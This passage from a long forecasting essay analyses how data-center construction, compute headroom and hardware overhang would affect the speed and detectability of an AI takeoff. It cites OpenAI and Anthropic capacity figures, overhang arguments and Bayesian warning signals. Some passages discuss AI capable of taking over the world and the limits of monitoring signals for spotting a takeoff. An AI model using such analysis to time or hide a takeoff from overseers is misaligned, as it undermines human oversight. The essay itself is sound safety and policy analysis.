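If its compute grew steadily between the last two rows, OpenAI would pass ten times the compute it had at onset in late 2029, about 34 months into the takeoff, but it wouldn't get near a hundred times.

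The 40% annual improvement may be too high for the later years. A fleet's average compute per megawatt rises quickly only while most of its chips are new. OpenAI's rose by about 43% in 2025, from roughly 640 to 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt, when its power tripled. Between 2027 and 2030 its power would grow by only 36% a year, so old chips would make up more of the fleet unless OpenAI replaced them. If the average improved by 25% a year, the multiple for 2030 would fall from 21 to 13. If it improved by 40% a year but OpenAI ended 2026 with 4 GW, the multiple would be 29.

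A larger problem is that contracts cover only part of the 30 GW. The largest known contract is the lease Deutscher reported for the 10 GW campus. If the 12 GW arrives as forecast, none of it is at that campus, and the whole campus opens by the end of 2030, OpenAI would then have 22 GW, four times its power at onset. Its compute would be 15 times the onset level if efficiency improves by 40% a year, and just under 10 times at 25% a year.

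Between February and July 2026, OpenAI raised its planned compute spending from around $600 billion to $856 billion, although it had lowered its expected cash burn to $278 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The larger plan makes the 30 GW somewhat more believable, but it depends on a great deal of future revenue.

OpenAI's pipeline covers the first case by definition. It probably covers the tenfold case too, but only by about 2030, and with little to spare if the campus is late. It falls short of the hundredfold case by a factor of roughly five to ten, so a takeoff that needed that much compute would force OpenAI to start construction well beyond its present plans.

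These multiples also depend on when the takeoff begins. If it had begun at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.9 GW, the same 30 GW would come to about 85 times the onset compute. The multiple shrinks as the company builds the planned capacity, so an analyst has to repeat the test each year with the latest targets.

### Renting compute from other companies

A developer can also add compute without new construction by renting chips that somebody else has been using. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10–15% of it. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

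As the leading companies grow, they have less room to expand by renting existing chips. If OpenAI has 5.5 GW now, it probably has around 7 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of a world total of 27 million. Even if it rented every other AI chip in the world, it would have only about four times as much compute. Renting could meet a smaller need or speed up the early part of a tenfold expansion, but the rest of that expansion would require new chips.

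### Burtsev's physical-headroom model

The calculations so far start with the developer's compute. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts with the software and works out when hardware would hold it back. The model covers the period from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of valuable tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance under the same tests. It uses four quantities:

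- *C*<sub>phys</sub> is the effective compute that the available infrastructure can support.
- *C*<sub>req</sub> is the compute needed to run an AI with a given capability. It rises exponentially with capability.
- *F*, the physical headroom, is *C*<sub>phys</sub> divided by the *C*<sub>req</sub> of AGI, at the moment when software alone would reach AGI.
- *Q* is the *C*<sub>req</sub> of ASI divided by the *C*<sub>req</sub> of AGI.

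A developer can deploy a capability only when *C*<sub>phys</sub> is at least *C*<sub>req</sub>. If *F* is 8, then when the software arrives the world has eight times the compute it needs for AGI, so *F* measures how far companies have built ahead.

For illustration, Burtsev sets *Q* at 100 and lets physical compute grow at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, which is 28% a year or a doubling every 33 months. The software progresses fairly slowly, reaching AGI in about 13 years and ASI 11.8 years later. With *F* at 8, hardware stays ahead of the software throughout. With *F* at 2, hardware runs short between AGI and ASI, which lengthens the transition. With *F* at 0.75, hardware runs short before AGI, which delays both AGI and ASI.

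The growth rate is far below what the industry has achieved recently, and the result depends heavily on it. Enough compute for ASI exists *t* years after the software reaches AGI, where

*t* = ln(*Q*/*F*) ÷ growth rate

This is the hardware-delay formula again, with *Q*/*F* as the multiple still needed. Annual growth factors of 2.6 and 3.3 correspond to continuous rates of about 0.96 and 1.19 per year.

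| Headroom at AGI (*F*) | Growth of 28% a year | Growth of 2.6 times a year | Growth of 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 15.6 years | 4.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.75 | 19.6 years | 5.1 years | 4.1 years |

At 28% annual growth, two of the three cases take longer than the 11.8 years needed for the software, but none do at recent growth rates. Even with *F* at 0.75, hardware would delay AGI by only three or four months and wouldn't delay ASI at all.

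That conclusion holds only if software progresses slowly. Burtsev also models paths in which AI speeds up AI research more strongly. These paths have no hardware limit, and on the fastest one software goes from AGI to ASI in 0.45 years. If software followed that path, the growth rates in the table imply that enough compute for ASI would arrive 1.7 to 4.7 years after the software, even at recent rates. Hardware therefore delays a fast takeoff much more than a slow one, unless companies have already built close to the full hundredfold increase in compute by the time AGI arrives.

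On the model's slow path, AGI arrives around 2039. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year until then, as it has recently, it would multiply more than 200,000 times, which won't happen without an enormous change in the economy. Recent growth rates suit a takeoff in the next few years, while a rate of 28% might be reasonable for the late 2030s.

The model also assumes that software keeps improving while hardware is short, so researchers could develop an ASI without the compute to run it. Burtsev notes that compute can affect the research feedback as well, but leaves this out to isolate the effect on deployment. Davidson and Epoch AI disagree about whether research can continue on too little compute. If it can't, the shortage slows the software too, and the delays in the table are too short. Burtsev presents *Q* and the growth rate as assumptions, and nobody has measured *Q* or *F*.

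### The compute shortage of 2026

Compute shortages in 2026 give some reason to doubt that companies had built ahead of need. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling as newer chips replaced them, but Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that these rents began to rise sharply. AI providers, especially Anthropic, tightened their usage limits or switched from flat rates to charging by use. In its investor memo, which Tangermann quotes, OpenAI called compute "a product constraint". In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even with record spending, the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

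At least one leading company deliberately limited its spending on compute. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accused some competitors of taking too much risk and said that his own company was spending somewhat less than others. Taekim thinks Anthropic will probably suffer for underestimating demand. Epoch AI had expected cautious investors to hold back in this way. Taekim's account suggests that Anthropic's compute was behind its customers' needs rather than ahead of them.

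Demand may also be growing too fast for the shortage to end soon. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a second in late 2025 if they had all been running one large open model. The low figure is for the very long inputs that AI agents often use. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, but it was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply in about 18 months even if supply started at five times demand.

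Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because it doesn't know the size of the models that customers are using. Prices and rationing are better evidence, and both indicate that very little usable compute stood idle in 2026.

However, front-loading only requires compute to exist before onset, so chips already in use count too. A chip serving customers already has a building, power and cooling. This reply assumes that a developer could and would move chips from customers to research. Doing so would at most double research compute at a company that splits its compute evenly between the two, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. One doubling would cut the delay in the tenfold case from 23 months to 16 at the fastest growth rate, and from 40 to 28 at the slowest.

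The shortage has also made companies order further ahead. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. In a separate deal, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's technology, for up to 5 GW of new capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Customers in 2026 are paying for compute that could be used in a takeoff in 2028.

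### Aging chips

Compute built too early could no longer be useful by the time a takeoff begins. According to Second Thoughts, the usual assumption was that AI chips would stay useful for three to five years.

Retiring old chips matters little while the total stock of compute grows quickly. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, only about 2% of it is more than four years old, so scrapping that share barely reduces the total. Retirement would matter if purchases stopped. If nobody bought a chip after December 2026 and owners scrapped every chip at the age of four, about 85% of today's compute would remain at the end of 2028, about 60% at the end of 2029, and none by the end of 2030. The rise in H100 rents suggests that owners will keep chips for longer than four years if they have nothing to replace them with.

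Old chips may still be less useful than the count suggests. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, while running AI agents also takes fast memory and fast links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agents, by a measure that includes these, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a takeoff depended mainly on running more AI researchers, early chips would therefore contribute less than the count implies. The wait for new capacity would also be shorter, since capacity growing 4.6-fold a year doubles about every five and a half months.

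### A financial bust

All the delays above assume that companies keep buying. Wang and Chen describe AI as a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think the largest infrastructure companies have real revenue, while speculative data-center projects and some highly valued private AI companies look fragile. In some parts of the industry, capital expenditure has grown faster than the income from it.

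The spending is already large enough to be hard to increase. Epoch AI puts it at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US output, and notes that it takes up most of the operating profits of the giant cloud companies. But Epoch AI also concluded from Anthropic's borrowing in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders seemed willing to rely on the company's long-term commitments. That borrowing took place in a good year, so it doesn't show whether lenders would be as willing in a downturn.

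A rough calculation for a bust again starts with a stock of chips that has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, and assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. If spending then stays flat, tenfold growth takes about 52 months. If spending halves in the first year and stays at that level, it takes about 71 months. Both figures leave out chip retirements, which would lengthen them slightly.

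So a bust before onset could add years to the hardware delay in the tenfold and hundredfold cases. It wouldn't lengthen the delay in the first case, because bankruptcies don't destroy chips. Creditors would sell or rent them, probably cheaply, and a developer on the verge of a takeoff would be an obvious customer.

### Underused sites

Some of the compute in the count may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. An analyst who used the sales figure could therefore have overstated the running total by two thirds, equal to about five months of growth at a seven-month doubling time.

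Other sites are running, but their owners have no good use for them. According to Second Thoughts, for example, xAI couldn't make use of Colossus 1. A count by developer would have included the site's chips in the compute available for a takeoff at xAI, where a takeoff was unlikely, but they ended up at Anthropic, where one was more likely. Underused sites make a count by developer unreliable even when the world total is right.

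Even busy chips do less than their specifications allow. Epoch AI calibrated its model of inference against 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Part of the bandwidth shortfall is time the chips spend communicating with each other, which the model doesn't treat separately. If AI researchers doubled the effective bandwidth, the same chips could serve up to twice as many requests when memory bandwidth was the limit. That would be a software improvement, so analysts who already include such gains in their estimates of software progress shouldn't count them again as hardware.

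## Whether building early makes a takeoff more or less abrupt

Building data centers early shortens the wait for hardware, and it may also change how suddenly AI improves once a takeoff begins. People on both sides of this question want to avoid a hardware overhang, in which a lot of compute is already available to the first AI that can use it, but they disagree about what causes one. Some think early AI progress is safer because powerful AI would arrive while compute is still scarce, and could then improve only as fast as new hardware appeared. Others think building early increases the amount of compute available when that AI arrives.

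### What counts as an overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. In an overhang, as soon as there is one powerful AI, there are probably a great many. If the software is developed while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

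Other writers use "overhang" differently. *Taboo "compute overhang"* advises people to define the term every time or avoid it. Its preferred definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A commenter suggests a third meaning, which is how much more intelligence an AI could get out of the same hardware by improving its own software.

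Chess is an example of the third kind. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. So ordinary PCs were powerful enough for champion-level chess three years before the match, but nobody had the software.

Buying chips early adds to the first two kinds of overhang, because the developer can run more copies and train a bigger model. It doesn't create the third kind, but it multiplies its effect, because better software then runs on more machines.

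### The 2010 argument

The case for early AI goes back to a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). The paper responded to a popular forecast that cheap computers would soon exceed the human brain's processing power and that human-level AI would follow within about two decades.

Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), accepts the first half of that forecast but questions the second. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, yet machine intelligence hadn't improved nearly as much. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 people over ten years.

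The two authors then considered what would happen after the first human-level AI:

- **If hardware is the limit,** researchers build the AI as soon as they can afford the machines. It uses nearly all the compute they can get, so they can't run many more copies. The AI improves about as fast as hardware does.
- **If software is the limit,** hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough. When somebody finally has the missing insight, there is enough compute to run many copies, or faster and bigger versions, right away. The takeoff is sharp.

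An early takeoff should therefore be fairly smooth and a late one abrupt. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

The 2010 argument is about when AI arrives, not when data centers are built. At the time, buyers of phones, PCs and games paid for better chips, so hardware got cheaper every year whatever AI researchers did, and a later arrival meant more hardware would be available. Today companies order chips and buildings specifically for AI, so the amount of compute at a given date is partly their choice. The argument supports getting to human-level AI while there is little hardware, but it doesn't show that buying a lot of hardware early is safe.

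Sandberg suggested that if software turned out to be the limit, society might want institutions that were ready for an unexpected breakthrough, or might even want to slow the improvement of chips deliberately. He doubted that anyone would agree to such a slowdown.

### From Bostrom to OpenAI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the overhang part of a more general theory. The fourth chapter, the subject of the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, is about how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. Bostrom's answer is a ratio:

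rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. When there is spare hardware (an overhang), recalcitrance is low because a developer can improve the AI just by giving it more machines. But the spare hardware runs out, so an overhang gives the takeoff a large one-time boost and doesn't sustain it.

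*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same idea to a pause in AI development. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, lifting it could set off an explosive advance that would be riskier than steady progress. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous AI could run on consumer hardware, and nobody could control it.

Bostrom also cares more about time late in the process, because safety researchers will probably learn fastest once they can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In many of his model's scenarios, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Scarce compute would impose some of that delay automatically, but a developer with a large overhang would have to choose to leave its machines idle while competitors used theirs.

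OpenAI used similar reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). Many people at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. OpenAI thought an early start would make coordination easier and would probably lead to a slower takeoff, because less spare compute would have accumulated. A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve safety problems by experiment.

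A footnote adds that creating AGI seemed to require huge amounts of compute, so the world would know who was working on it. The hope of getting warning from hardware is nearly the same, but it concerns when a takeoff will begin rather than who is building AGI.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* questioned the statement, comparing it to ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat.

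### The objection to Altman's chip plans

A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the plan in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. He argued that human-level AI will probably take an unprecedented amount of compute, close to the economic limit. If so, a shortage of chips would slow any further progress. Making chips more plentiful would remove that constraint without helping anyone understand AI better. Lovely thought Altman was planning to enlarge the same overhang that Altman had warned about.

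Lovely didn't expect Altman to get the $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

In the comments on a repost of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, one reader defended Altman's plan on the grounds that anything that speeds up AI now leaves less catching up to do later. Another replied with two thought experiments. If the next hundred years of technical progress all happened tonight, powerful AI would arrive tomorrow, which would be about as sudden as a takeoff could be, so speeding everything up doesn't always make a takeoff gentler. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then resumed work, the takeoff would be just as fast as before, so delay alone doesn't make it more abrupt.

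Whether building early makes a takeoff more or less abrupt depends on which input is the bottleneck. To keep a takeoff slow, you'd want to advance every input except the bottleneck, so that nothing is waiting to be released when the bottleneck goes away. If chips are the bottleneck, as OpenAI seems to assume in its 2023 argument, making more of them is the wrong approach. I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether chips are the bottleneck.

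A commenter who works on AI chips gave a better defense of building early. When chips go straight into working clusters, developers get immediate feedback, so they find problems with each generation of AI before they can run the next. The dangerous case, in this view, is a world full of idle, general-purpose chips. Today's AI chips are also specialized for one kind of network and might run a very different kind badly. But a hundred new factories would still leave the world with more usable chips, even if each chip were less flexible.

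Lovely later wrote in the thread that the article had aged well, because OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion of compute deals in 2025.

### How many copies could the training machines run?

The part of the 2010 argument that predicts a smooth takeoff assumes that the first human-level AI uses nearly all the affordable compute, so developers can't run many copies. Modern AI models don't fit that assumption very well, because training one takes far more compute than running it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. One instance can also answer many requests at once.

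When training ends, the developer still has the machines. The number of copies they can run is

copies = training operations ÷ (training time × operations per second for one copy)

Suppose training takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines then perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. If one copy of the trained model uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the same machines can run about 1.2 million copies at once.

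*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 post by a writer called devrandom, reaches the same total by another route. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 chips. One chip can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, and devrandom allows 40 tokens a second per copy:

24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million

The match is a coincidence. Meta's cluster was much smaller than the one in the first example, but each copy of the model also needed much less compute to run.

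A bigger model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of copies. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token of training data, and running the model takes 2 per parameter for each token it produces. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second for one copy)

With Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training and 40 tokens a second, this gives 130,000 copies. Reaching 1.2 million copies would take about 130 trillion tokens, or equivalent compute in other kinds of training. So the example is optimistic for a model trained like Llama 3, but the number of copies rises as developers put more data or training into each parameter.

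All of this assumes that chips do arithmetic as efficiently when they run copies as during training. They usually don't, since memory often holds them back, and the real number would be lower. It also assumes that one copy can do human-level work at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Nobody knows that, and the result depends on it completely:

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies on the training machines |
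|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.2 million |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 12,000 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 120 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 |

The last row is Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case. Developers could get closer to it by letting models use more compute on each request, as reasoning models do. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if performance depends on this extra compute, each copy takes more compute to run and a developer can serve fewer at once. The first human-level AI might then be expensive and rare even though the machines that trained it were enormous. The same could happen if a developer reached human level early by combining many weaker models, which devrandom suggests as a way to reduce the overhang.

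Early building matters here because a developer has more machines than it used for training. If chips sustain 40% of their peak rate, the training run in the example takes about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The sites that only Anthropic uses have roughly 1.8 million. A developer with that many could run 14 million copies of the AI, instead of the 1.2 million it could run on the training chips alone, or start a training run 12 times as large. Every further chip it installs before the AI arrives increases both the number of copies it could run and the size of the training run it could start.

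### What the number of copies leaves out

A million copies of a researcher would not make a research program a million times as productive, because their experiments need chips from the same pool that runs the copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that a leading company would use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, with 35% going to their experiments and 20% to generating training data. In the example, running researchers on 5–10% of the compute would leave 60,000 to 120,000 copies. How much they could achieve with so few experiments depends on how much compute bottlenecks limit research, which, as discussed earlier, is disputed.

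The number of copies also doesn't show how well they would work together. Several commenters on devrandom's post doubted that a hundred thousand instances of one model would add up to a smarter one, because they would share the same blind spots and because human organizations get more done than one person without being much cleverer. Others thought identical copies would have a big advantage, because what one learns can be sent to all the others as an update. Both points seem right, but they matter for different kinds of work. A huge number of copies is most useful for work that divides into independent pieces, such as testing thousands of small changes to a training method, and much less useful for a problem that needs one very good idea.

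The jump from one copy to a million happens once, when training ends, so it doesn't show how fast the number of copies would grow afterward. Further growth would need more chips or better software, so part of the 2010 argument still holds. If hardware is the limit, the takeoff could start with a sudden jump that the authors didn't expect and then slow to the pace of construction.

### When each side is right

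The hypothetical developer with 2 million H100-equivalents has 10 million by January 2029 if it builds early, but not until January 2032 if it builds on demand.

First suppose that AI that can automate research depends on a software breakthrough in January 2031, and can run on 2 million H100-equivalents. Early building doesn't bring the breakthrough forward, but it gives the developer five times as much compute on that day, both for running copies of the AI and for experiments. In the production function from the earlier estimate, multiplying both inputs by five multiplies research effort by five, whatever the value of ρ. If researchers get in each other's way (λ = 0.6), software progress starts 5<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 2.6, times as fast as it would have without early building, so Lovely's side is right in this case.

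Now suppose that the developer needs 10 million H100-equivalents to train and test the same AI. Early building then brings the takeoff forward by three years, but it leaves no surplus compute, because developing the AI required all 10 million.

| | Builds early | Builds on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Software is the limit | Onset in 2031, with five times the compute needed | Onset in 2031, with no surplus |
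| Compute is the limit | Onset in 2029, with no surplus | Onset in 2032, with a surplus only if spending surges |

OpenAI's argument depends on the case in the lower right cell. AI built early would take off less abruptly than AI built later only if waiting would let compute accumulate, or let someone buy a great deal of it at once. In an extreme example from the chip specialist in the comments, investors ignore AI for 20 years while the cost of compute halves every two or three years. Compute would then be about 256 times cheaper, and $7 trillion worth of chips would cost $27 billion. A single large company could pay for that out of one year's budget, and the results might be very sudden.

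A rush to buy compute seems likely at some point after onset, whether or not companies had built early. Epoch AI mentions an economic model, GATE, in which the best strategy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI considers that result dubious because real investors don't know what they would get for the money, but an AI that visibly automated research would remove much of their doubt. New data centers and chip factories take years to build, so a late surge in spending would be large, slow and easy to see. That is much better for outsiders than a surplus of compute that is already running.

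One important exception is that factories can switch from other products to AI chips much faster than anyone can build a new factory. According to Second Thoughts, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could easily redirect that capacity. Greenblatt and Mallen observed that AI accounted for only about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production when they wrote. Converting the rest would have multiplied the output of AI chips by almost seven without any new factories. The current boom uses up that reserve, leaving less for a later surge, which is probably the best argument that early building makes a takeoff less abrupt.

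Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about a 60% chance that the reserve and ordinary growth would be enough. In that case, developers would build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise compute production more than tenfold above its existing trend. If developers do need that increase, they'll have to build many new chip factories. That would slow the transition, make AI's importance obvious to everyone, and give companies such as ASML, and the countries they are in, some influence over what happens. These numbers are Greenblatt and Mallen's personal judgments, which they said they might well change.

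For most of the time since 2010, capability has risen roughly in step with compute. Lovely estimates that training compute has grown about a hundred-millionfold, and each big increase brought better models. The shortage of 2026 suggests that developers used new chips as soon as they could get them. On this evidence, early building has so far mainly made AI arrive sooner, in steps that people could watch.

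The speed-ups of 2026, however, suggest that building early makes a takeoff more abrupt. METR didn't attribute Anthropic's speed-up to faster growth in training compute, and if OpenAI's came from starting to use compute it already had, it released a small hardware overhang. The more progress now depends on software, the more abrupt the boom's compute will make the start of a takeoff, even if that compute made progress more gradual in the years before.

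## Choosing signals that still give warning

Large-scale data-center construction is now a poor sign that a takeoff is close, because companies would be building anyway. An analyst can judge any other signal by asking how much more likely people are to see it when a takeoff is close than when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, uses that ratio to revise the probability that a takeoff is close.

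### How far a signal should move an estimate

The analyst first has to decide what "near" means, for example within the next 12 months, and how likely that seems before looking at the signal. Probabilities are easiest to revise as odds (20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25):

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if onset is near, divided by the chance of seeing it if onset isn't near. Here is the rule applied to large-scale building, with invented numbers:

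| | No boom | Commercial boom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it if onset is near | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Chance of seeing it if onset isn't near | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 1.12 |
| Odds, starting from 0.25 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Estimate, starting from 20% | 67% | 22% |

The boom makes data-center building likely whether or not a takeoff is coming, so seeing more building hardly changes the estimated chance of a takeoff.

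A halt in building would be more informative. During the boom, the chance of seeing no large-scale building is 0.05 if onset is near and 0.15 if it isn't, so a halt would lower the estimated chance that onset is near from 20% to about 8%. The drop should perhaps be smaller, since a takeoff could run on data centers that companies have already finished.

A higher estimate is useful only if it changes what someone does. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. An official who would act at 50% would act on an estimate of 67% but not on one of 22%. An official who would take a minor precaution at 15% should have taken it before looking at any signal.

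The chance of a false alarm also grows the longer people watch a signal. A signal that appears in one ordinary year out of ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five ordinary years. After a false alarm or two, people may ignore it.

Several weak signals can combine into a strong one, but only if they are independent. Three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 8, as strong a signal as construction was without the boom. However, chip orders, memory prices and capital expenditure all rise when customers buy more AI, so an analyst who multiplied their ratios would count the same boom three times.

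### Five hardware signals

The table compares five hardware signals, starting from the same 20%. The chances are again invented, and the reasons for them follow.

| Signal | Who can see it | Time before the extra compute works | Chance if near | Chance if not | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High total spending | Anyone who reads company accounts | Months to two years | 0.95 | 0.85 | 22% |
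| Spending far above trend | The same people | Months to two years | 0.4 | 0.15 | 40% |
| A surge in orders for chip-making equipment and memory | Suppliers, and investors in part | About two years for equipment, less for memory | 0.3 | 0.2 | 27% |
| Building without customers to explain it | Analysts who compare sites with revenue | One to two years | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50% |
| A larger share of compute for research | The company and anyone it lets in | None | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |

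Total spending is the easiest signal to follow but the least useful, because it rises with prices as well as with compute and leaves out governments and private companies that publish no accounts.

Departures from the spending trend are a better signal in principle, but the analyst has to choose a trend. On Vanguard's figures, the giant cloud companies' capital expenditure rose 73% in 2025. Another 73% rise would have brought it to about $718 billion in 2026, and the actual figure was 8% higher. The four largest companies raised their own spending plans by more than that, about 14%, between January and the end of the year. A useful alarm would therefore need a high threshold, perhaps 30% above trend, and would still miss any takeoff that fits within the committed pipeline.

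Equipment orders give the longest notice, but a takeoff would depend on new equipment only if it needed far more chips than existing factories can make. Manufacturers could switch production lines from phone chips to AI chips without ordering much equipment, and the signal would miss the shift. False alarms could come from buyers who stockpile machines before export controls take effect, or from phone and computer makers who need more memory.

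Construction beyond what customer demand can explain would be more suspicious, but there was little sign of it in 2026. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The cloud companies' spending less than doubled in each of the last two years. If revenue stalled and construction continued, companies might want the compute for research, but more likely they would be finishing buildings ordered before demand fell. The first year of a slump could therefore look much like preparation for a takeoff. The signal also misses a developer that builds for real customers and later takes the chips away from them.

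The share of compute used for research is the most direct of the five signals. A developer that raises it from 50% to 80% gets 60% more research compute without building anything. Outsiders would notice only side effects such as higher prices and tighter usage limits, but the 2026 compute shortage also caused both. The share may also stay constant during a takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff in which the developer spends half its compute on capability research throughout, so watching for a rise in the share would give no warning.

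All the hardware signals are weaker outside the United States. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American, even though Epoch includes smaller sites when they are abroad. In China, operators often put a data center's electrical substation inside a plain rectangular building, which hides one of the three features that analysts use to tell data centers from warehouses. Permit records also vary a lot between countries. The US think tank IFP wants American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese laboratories, regulators and chip companies, and to warn senior officials when AI development there poses an imminent risk. This monitoring might give officials warning, but the public would probably not hear about it.

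### A backward check on 2026

The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic is a real case for testing whether data-center construction gives warning. METR dated the change to around October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026. If construction gives warning, it should have departed from its trend before October 2025, or at least before METR published.

The available figures show no clear departure:

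- The largest site's compute was still on its seven-month doubling trend in May 2026.
- The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, slower than its average since 2022.
- Spending in 2026 was 8% above a simple extrapolation, but the whole year came after the speed-up had begun, and part of the increase was due to higher prices.

Work began at six more Stargate sites between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, around the time Anthropic's progress sped up. The sites can't have contributed to that progress, because they were for OpenAI and most weren't due to open until late 2028, but an observer could have mistaken the construction starts for a successful warning. Anthropic did get a large block of extra compute in 2026 by renting Colossus 1, which xAI had finished long before.

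These figures are yearly or irregular, so a short burst of construction in mid-2025 might not show up in them. A monthly count of the data-center capacity, in gigawatts, on which work had begun would be a better test.

Even a clean result would be only one case. Suppose an analyst thinks construction is equally likely to be a good signal or a useless one. A good signal departs from trend before 80% of takeoffs and in 10% of ordinary years, while a useless one has a 10% chance of departing whether or not a takeoff is near. One takeoff without a departure lowers the probability that construction is a good signal from 50% to 18%. But a doubling in the pace of progress may not be the onset of a takeoff. If there is an even chance that it is, a doubling without a departure lowers that probability only to 38%.

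Anthropic's speed-up is also a poor guide to a takeoff that needs ten times as much compute, because nobody has seen such a takeoff. A single case can't show how often construction gives false alarms; an analyst would need several years in which construction surged and no takeoff followed.

### Signals inside the laboratories

A measured speed-up in AI research is the most direct evidence that a takeoff has started. It can't predict a takeoff years ahead, but outsiders need to know that one has started if they are to use any hardware delay.

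Anthropic's reports show how much a warning signal depends on who measures it. In a public report in August 2026, the company described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after that date.

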